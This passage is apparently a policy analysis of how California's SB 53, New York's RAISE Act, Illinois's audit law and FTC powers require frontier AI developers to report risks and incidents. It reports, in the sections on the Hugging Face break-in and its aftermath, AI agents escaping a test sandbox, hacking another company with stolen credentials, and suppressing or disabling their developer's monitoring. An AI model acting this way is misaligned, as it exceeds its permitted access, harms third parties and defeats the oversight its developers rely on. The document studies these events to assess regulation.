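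State Senator Scott Wiener first introduced a broader bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the tech industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this led to an expert working group, whose report emphasized whistleblower protection and leading safety practices. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

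The bill lost two provisions before it became law. One draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Earlier drafts would also have let the Attorney General revise the main definitions. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only advises the legislature on changes once a year, starting by 1 January 2027.

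### Who must report, and about which models

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general and adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In the example that BIS's proposed rule left open, a main run of 7.5 × 10^25 operations and later stages of 3 × 10^25 add up to 1.05 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold.

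SB 53 doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU's Recital 111 includes. A developer that trains a small model on a large model's outputs could therefore probably leave the computation used to generate those outputs out of the small model's total.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. The developer in the test case would have qualified on the first day of its training run, but the status of the partly trained model is less clear. If a model caused an accident a quarter of the way through training, its developer could argue from the words "was trained" that it was not yet a frontier model.

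A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But a laboratory that sells nothing and has no rich affiliate never counts as large, however much it spends.

A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside organization mainly for testing or development does not count as deployment.

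Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer's work includes storing and using the model as well as developing and deploying it. In the incident, the model must do one of three things:

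- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage, so it does not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

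### The four channels

**The published framework.** Every large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website, describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers and protects unreleased model weights. Two subjects concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

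The developer must also comply with its own framework. The state can therefore enforce what used to be a voluntary promise, though the developer still decides what to promise.

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps the framework required. They can put these summaries in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model.

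Large frontier developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling OES in writing. The law doesn't define "reasonable" or describe a way for OES to reject a schedule. Even three months may be slow, because if a company's best internal model is only about two months ahead of its public ones, as METR estimated for early 2026, a summary could arrive after the model it describes has gone on sale.

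Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law doesn't define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to define it themselves. A developer that counts from an automatic alarm will report sooner than one that counts from when its engineers agree on what happened.

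OES's reporting form only has to ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, so the victim of a break-in could alert the state even if the developer didn't. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What stays confidential

Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. SB 53 has no procedure for OES to demand the unredacted versions. The Attorney General would have to obtain them through an investigation or a lawsuit.

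The incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports that the state receives are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report that anonymizes and combines the details of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employee reports.

The internal-use summaries are the most secret of these documents. The law expressly lets OES and the Attorney General pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The law also requires no annual report on them, and OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. A legislator who wanted to know what California had learned about internal models might not be able to see the only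 documents on the subject.

### False statements, employees and fines

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so a statement in a blog post or interview could violate it. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

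Employees are the people most likely to notice that a developer's statement is false. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

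A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee, since the company usually holds most of the evidence about why it fired someone.

The definition of a covered employee leaves out most of a developer's staff. An engineer who builds training software and learns by accident that a safety report is wrong would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report violations, but it would be less helpful to someone worried about a danger that involves no violation.

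SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. For the developer in the test case, $1 million is less than four and a half hours' revenue. It is 100 times the maximum fine under section 705 of the Defense Production Act and a sixtieth of the EU maximum. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each missing quarterly summary counts as one, a developer that sent none for a year could owe up to $4 million.

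SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. The Attorney General might still sue it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

### The test case under SB 53

In the test case, the developer's new model exceeds the compute threshold, and the developer's revenue makes it a large frontier developer. The more efficient variant is not a frontier model.

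| Channel | New model | More efficient variant |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Must cover the model, released or not | Need not cover it |
| Transparency report | Due only if the developer deploys the model | Not due, even on release |
| Internal-use summary | Due every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Not due |
| Incident report | Due if the event meets the definition | Voluntary |

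California would receive information about the new model even if the developer had no plans to release it and no researchers in Paris. The EU might never get that information. But the information is less detailed than a European Model Report, and only the framework would be public. The framework would describe how the developer handles internal models in general and might not reveal that this one exists.

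For the variant, the result depends on the older model the developer already sells. If that model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the company remains a frontier developer and must keep a framework and protect its covered employees. Those protections cover risks from any foundation model, including ones below the threshold, so a covered employee could warn the Attorney General about the variant even though the company had no duty to report it. If the older model is also below 10^26, the company is not a frontier developer and SB 53 requires nothing of it.

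The Department of Technology can recommend a different threshold. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered, which is hard if the threshold is based on training compute and much easier if it is based on revenue.

### Whether the state would learn about faster research

If nobody at the developer believes that the halved project times could lead to a catastrophe, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report them to the state.

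The internal-use duty applies to assessments of catastrophic risk, and a fast research team is not a catastrophic risk in itself. For it to count as one, someone would have to show how the speed-up could lead to a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. For example, staff who receive twice as many results may check each one less carefully and miss signs that the model's successor is evading control. But the developer initially judges whether that danger is foreseeable and material.

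If the developer did assess this danger and found it negligible, it would still have to send OES a summary, because the duty covers "any assessment". But the law doesn't specify what the summary must contain, so a single sentence such as "we reviewed the use of our models in research and found no catastrophic risk" might be enough. OES would then learn that the developer uses its models in research, but not how much difference they make.

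If the developer never assessed the danger, it would have nothing to summarize. It can't avoid assessments entirely, because it has to follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses risks from internal use. But the framework could require a full assessment only when a model passes a threshold in biology or hacking, and the new model might double the speed of research without passing either.

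The answer would change if the developer's framework listed research speed among its danger thresholds. The developer would then have to measure the speed-up and act on the result, and leaving the measurement out of the summary would be harder to justify. The ban on misleading statements would also matter if the developer told OES that the model had little effect on its research and based its risk assessment on that claim. Both protections depend on what the developer has written down, so developers benefit from writing down less.

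OES could ask the developer how much faster its researchers work, but SB 53 gives it no power to require an answer. BIS could have put the same question in a mandatory survey.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known test of SB 53's incident definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face. One of the two models under test was unreleased (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). California's position was that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

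That seems surprising, because the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes both a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the law defines a critical safety incident separately, with four alternatives. Assuming OpenAI's models were above the compute threshold, those alternatives apply as follows.

1. **Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury.** The agents entered another company's servers, but no one was hurt. Even the theft of a frontier model's complete weights would not count under this clause unless it led to an injury.

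2. **Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.** The conduct fits, but the scale doesn't. On the natural reading, a catastrophic risk materializes when the casualties or the $1 billion in damage occur, and the known harm at Hugging Face was far smaller. One could argue that a risk of catastrophe materializes when the dangerous event begins, even if luck keeps the damage small. That reading would turn many near misses into reportable incidents, but it stretches the words.

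3. **Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again no one was hurt.

4. **Deception by the model against its developer.** This clause requires no injury, so it is the closest match. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

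The isolated environment was one of OpenAI's controls, and the agents subverted it, which meets one part of the fourth clause. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would escape and attack a real company. An agent that can find an unknown vulnerability and break into a company unsupervised is also some evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But the clause also requires deception against the developer, which is harder to show. Breaking out through a technical flaw is not obviously a deceptive technique, and the agents used stolen credentials to deceive Hugging Face's systems, not OpenAI. The case for reporting would be much stronger if OpenAI's records showed that the agents had hidden their activity from its monitors.

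A later event fits the fourth clause better. The Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were acting against the developer's own oversight outside a test. OpenAI would have had to report this only if the agents' methods were deceptive and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI did report it, the report is confidential.

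If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, the company would have had 15 days from discovering it. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured. If the new model in the test case carried out a similar break-in, the developer would probably not have to tell California, but it might have to tell the EU if the EU rules covered the model.

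### The first year

When the Mondaq guide was written, OES had not yet released an official reporting system, and its website gave only contact details for reports. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for only a month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, and the rule on system cards let them keep their existing format for new models. The main change in 2026 was that the Attorney General could penalize a company that failed to publish the required documents or did not keep its commitments. Less is publicly known about what developers told the state in private, since the law requires no public figures on incident or employee reports before 1 January 2027.

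In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed as a bill (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger protections to stop models from getting around internal security controls.

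Such monitoring would help developers notice incidents, but the state would not learn of them through monitoring alone. On 18 September, Newsom ordered a group of experts to consider how to keep the state informed. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), their task included widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control like that seen at Hugging Face.

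Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News, the claims are public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents.

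The lawsuit is also a dispute about disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), says OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, that it was engaging constructively with the Attorney General, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge facing every major laboratory.

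No court has yet decided who is right. If the state's account is accurate, a wider definition of "incident" would have solved only part of its problem, because an SB 53 report could be a few sentences long and Bonta wanted to know about every incident the company had found. He had to use his general investigative powers to request that information, and he was still requesting it months later.

### The Carnegie report and the experts' recommendations

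On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, written by Ziosi and colleagues with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* presents the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check the companies' claims.

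The report focuses on choices that the law leaves open, such as which companies the state should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A state that accepted a two-page framework in the first year would find it hard to demand 50 pages later. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. The halved project times in the test case would be an early step toward that automation.

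The state may well use the report, since one of the report's writers has joined OES. Another writer has moved to Anthropic, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. Readers may want to consider these moves when weighing the report's trust in companies.

Eight days later, Newsom's experts recommended going further. Their proposals, summarized in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would have the state set baseline safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The experts also proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and make its dangers more transparent. To enforce a cap, officials would need to know how much of a developer's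 research its models were doing, which SB 53 currently lets the developer in the test case keep to itself.

### Objections to the law's design

Critics have called SB 53 weak since before it took effect. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened it. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough" (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). Wiener defended it in February as a good national standard and took the companies' opposition as a sign that it was "actually doing something". Pho reports that by September Wiener was saying Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

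One complaint about SB 53 is that developers write their own rules. A company can be penalized for breaking a precise limit it set, but it is almost impossible to prove that it broke a promise to "take appropriate measures." Developers can also loosen their frameworks at any time if they publish the change and a justification. In defense of this approach, Ziosi and colleagues cite the companies' expertise and the risk of locking in a bad rule. Publication also helps a little, because journalists and rivals can compare frameworks and ask why one is vaguer than another. But that pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and the experts' call for state standards suggests that Newsom's advisers no longer consider it sufficient.

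Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the more basic criticism that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 doesn't let OES inspect an office, test a model or make a company answer follow-up questions. The statute therefore falls short of the "trust but verify" description that Ziosi and colleagues give it, although California has begun to develop the verification part. The state's 2026 audit laws regulate who may audit AI companies, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they don't require developers to hire an auditor.

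SB 53's small penalties are easier to defend than they look, because a developer that openly breaks the law invites an investigation that may lead to a larger case under other laws. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta is using such laws to ask the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls dangerous, which could cost it far more than $1 million. A developer's published framework may also supply evidence for such a case, because it records what the company claimed to be doing. The threat of a lawsuit deters companies whose failures are likely to become public, but it does much less to deter violations involving a secret internal model, where the expected penalty is $1 million multiplied by a small chance of discovery.

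The law could also reveal too much. The legislature accepted that reports on incidents and internal use could threaten public safety if they became public. A list of ways models have escaped, for example, would be useful to a hacker. The exemption from the Public Records Act and the limits on access inside OES address most of this risk, provided that OES can keep its computers secure. Redaction addresses the rest, but nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it removed a passage to stop an attacker or to avoid embarrassment.

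## Registration and audit laws in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, including its compute threshold, revenue test, and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. New York added a register of developers and an office that can write new reporting rules. Illinois added a yearly audit by an outside firm.

### New York's register and supervising office

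Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act close to SB 53 but removed a useful power. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version let the Attorney General read each developer's unredacted safety protocol. Under the final version, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

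New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The Act sets no separate date for registration, so a company already operating in the state needs to file by that date.

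The statement covers the company's names, its New York offices, its main owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially. The fine for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day. A full year of fines at the maximum rate would total $365,000, which the developer in the test case earns in about 100 minutes.

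The office publishes a list of registered developers, but the list doesn't have to mention any models. One of the contacts must receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies, but the Act doesn't expressly require the developer to answer these inquiries and sets no penalty for ignoring them.

The office's power to make rules is a stronger tool. It can add reporting or publication requirements if it finds they would help safety and transparency in line with the Act's purpose. The Act's examples include having developers send the office their frameworks and follow-up information after an incident, so New York could regain some of the access that the amendments removed. The office could also require every large developer to report how much its models speed up research. The legislature wrote that reporting should help the government monitor advanced capabilities that may threaten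 the public, which gives the office a reasonable answer to a developer who might object that the Act is about catastrophic risk, not productivity.

Such a rule would apply to every registered developer, so the office would not need to know about the new model before asking. But the Act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If the developer trained the new model elsewhere and no one in New York uses it, the model falls outside the Act, even if the developer sells its older model there.

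### Faster reports of the same incidents

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Act doesn't specify which of these controls, so a slow developer could try to count from its own formal determination. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test, which leaves less room for delay. Both states keep California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

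The shorter deadlines cover no new kinds of incident. Both states use California's four-part definition, and as California reads it, neither state would have required a report of the break-in at Hugging Face. New York's office could probably make a rule asking for reports of such events, but Illinois would probably have to amend its Act.

New York also has more control than California over the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The New York office must agree to any schedule other than the three-month default, whereas in California the developer only has to notify the state. The office can also pass the summaries to other government bodies, which SB 53 does not expressly allow.

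| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Express power to add reporting duties by rule | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

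If each missing quarterly summary counts as a violation, a developer that sent none for a year could owe $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, where repeat violations carry a higher penalty. For the developer in the test case, $10 million is still less than two days' revenue.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. If a company first becomes a large developer later, the audit duty applies to it after 90 days.

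The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and demonstrate competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by building a team of specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the findings. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

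The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in Section 15. However, the framework must include a procedure for identifying incidents, so the auditor can check whether the developer followed it.

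The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act allows the redactions even if officials ask to see the report, so they would probably need a separate investigation or a lawsuit to obtain the full version.

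### California's rules for auditors

California took a different approach in September 2026 with AB 1405, which regulates auditors without requiring audits. From 2029, anyone in California who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the state, according to Mondaq. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Illinois has no such waiting period, so a safety engineer who had sold their shares in a developer could leave and audit their old team a month later, though the report would have to disclose any conflict.

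SB 813 creates a voluntary tier above registration, in which the state gives credentials to "independent verification organizations" that developers can choose to hire. An audit may help reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm. Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organizations inside frontier developers.

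The California and Illinois systems don't fit together well. Registrants in California must list the California laws they audit under, which suggests that "state law" in AB 1405 means California law. A firm auditing a San Francisco developer for Illinois would then not have to register in California, even though it might be doing the most important AI audit there that year.

### What an auditor would find in the test case

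Suppose an auditor examines a developer under the Illinois law in spring 2028. The developer still uses its new model only internally, and its framework sets danger thresholds for biology and hacking but not for research speed.

The auditor would first need the compute records for the developer's large training runs to establish which models the framework covers. With these records, the auditor could identify the new model, which the developer may never have named in public, and check a claim that the more efficient variant used only 7.5 × 10^25 operations. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to demand such records.

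The framework also covers internal use, so the auditor would ask who uses the new model and who approved that use, then compare the model's test results with the thresholds for biology and hacking. If the results were below both thresholds, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied, even though the developer's researchers were working twice as fast.

The evidence of the speedup is mostly in records that a compliance audit has less reason to examine:

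| Record | What it would show | Does the audit cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and internal-use summaries | Whether the developer considered research speed | Yes |
| Logs of who used the model | Which teams rely on it, and how heavily | Probably, to check its internal use |
| Start and finish dates of research projects | The halved project times | Only if a framework promise or a public claim depends on them |
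| Staff surveys on productivity | How much faster researchers think they work | Usually not |
| Numbers of code changes and human reviewers | Whether people can keep up with the extra work | Perhaps, to check human oversight |

The last row is the auditor's best way to detect the speedup. If the developer promises in its framework that a person will review every important code change, the auditor can ask how many changes each reviewer handles. A sudden doubling would suggest that research had sped up, but it could also mean that the developer had split its changes into smaller pieces. The auditor would need the project dates to tell the difference, and the developer could refuse to provide them by arguing that they aren't "reasonably necessary".

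Even an auditor who discovered the speedup might not be able to tell the state. The Act only requires the audit report to cover compliance. If the auditor mentioned the speedup when describing the company's controls, the developer could redact the passage as a trade secret, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent the auditor from telling officials directly. The Act's whistleblower protections cover only the developer's employees who manage safety risks, not outside auditors.

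As in California, the result would change if the developer had specifically promised to measure automated research, or had made a misleading claim about it that played down catastrophic risk. Either would give the auditor a reason to demand the project dates. The audit is therefore a fairly good check on what a developer has said, but a poor way to discover a capability the developer never mentioned or measured.

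Supporters, including the Transparency Coalition in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, compare AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is fair for checking documents. But an Illinois auditor mostly checks a developer's conduct against a framework the developer wrote, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules that other companies also follow.

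### Objections about cost and conflicting rules

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three states' laws. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That reasoning supports auditing companies against their own frameworks, which they can update faster than a legislature can amend a law.

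Other free-market critics worry more about the number of states involved. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the country's experience with other digital technologies shows that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". He wants a single federal law to replace it.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement for frontier developers as nearly identical, apart from the Illinois audit. OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS also sees signs of a consensus around safety frameworks, and it counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of that consensus.

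Counts of state AI bills can also exaggerate the problem. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited about 1,200 bills introduced in 2026. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* replies that states enacted only 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025, and that just 33 of these regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a few demanding laws could cost a developer more than hundreds of minor ones.

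The extra cost is probably small for the companies concerned. A developer can write one framework for all three states and use the shortest incident deadline everywhere, but it still has to send reports to three governments, renew two registrations on different schedules and pay for the audit. If an audit cost $2 million, an illustrative figure, that would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for the developer in the test case. The shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger problem than their fees.

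All three state laws also let developers meet some duties by following a qualifying federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. New York limits this to incident reporting and still requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard for more of its duties, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. As of November 2026, Congress had not passed any of the proposals for mandatory audits, according to Tam's summary of frontier AI rules, *United States*.

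## Powers not written for AI: the FTC, securities law and Congress

Congress has not passed the federal standard that the state laws allow for, so federal officials who wanted answers from AI developers in 2026 relied on much older powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can question almost any business, securities law requires companies to inform their investors, and congressional committees can subpoena companies and their executives.

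### Two kinds of FTC demand

The FTC enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file "annual or special" reports that answer specific questions about their business, conduct, practices and management. The agency doesn't need to suspect a violation first. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that it can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

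If a company ignores a section 6(b) order for 30 days after a notice of default, it owes a fine of roughly $700, adjusted for inflation, for each further day it fails to answer. The developer in the test case earns that much in 11 seconds. The government can also ask a court to order the company to answer, as it can under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Anyone who willfully files a false report risks up to three years in prison. The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information from the answers, so the public usually sees only a general study.

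The FTC uses civil investigative demands to investigate possible violations of the law. Each demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may break. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, including from companies it doesn't suspect, such as a developer's cloud provider. The commissioners must first authorize the investigation by resolution. In November 2023 they passed a ten-year resolution for AI products and services, so staff working on an AI case need only one commissioner's signature for each demand.

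A company that receives a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses to comply, it is not automatically fined, and the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order. The company's answers are exempt from public records requests, but the FTC can use them in court and share them with other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential.

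The FTC has used section 6(b) on AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain three multibillion-dollar partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The companies had 45 days to answer questions about their agreements, their competitors and how the partnerships affected decisions on new products. They also had to hand over what they had told other governments, including foreign ones, in related inquiries. FTC staff published a report on the partnerships a year later. In September 2025 the agency sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions and their effects on children. Neither study focused on what unreleased models could do.

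### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official said the inquiry concerned unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and that formal demands could follow (ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)).

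Two weeks later, on 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC wants some of the companies' marketing materials. It also cites an unnamed source who says the agency plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives and send demands to other AI companies later.

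The request for marketing materials makes sense because a deception case needs a claim that misled someone. If a company advertised strong safeguards but its incident records showed they often failed, the FTC could compare the advertising with the records. CNA notes that the same law could apply to a company that conceals known security weaknesses.

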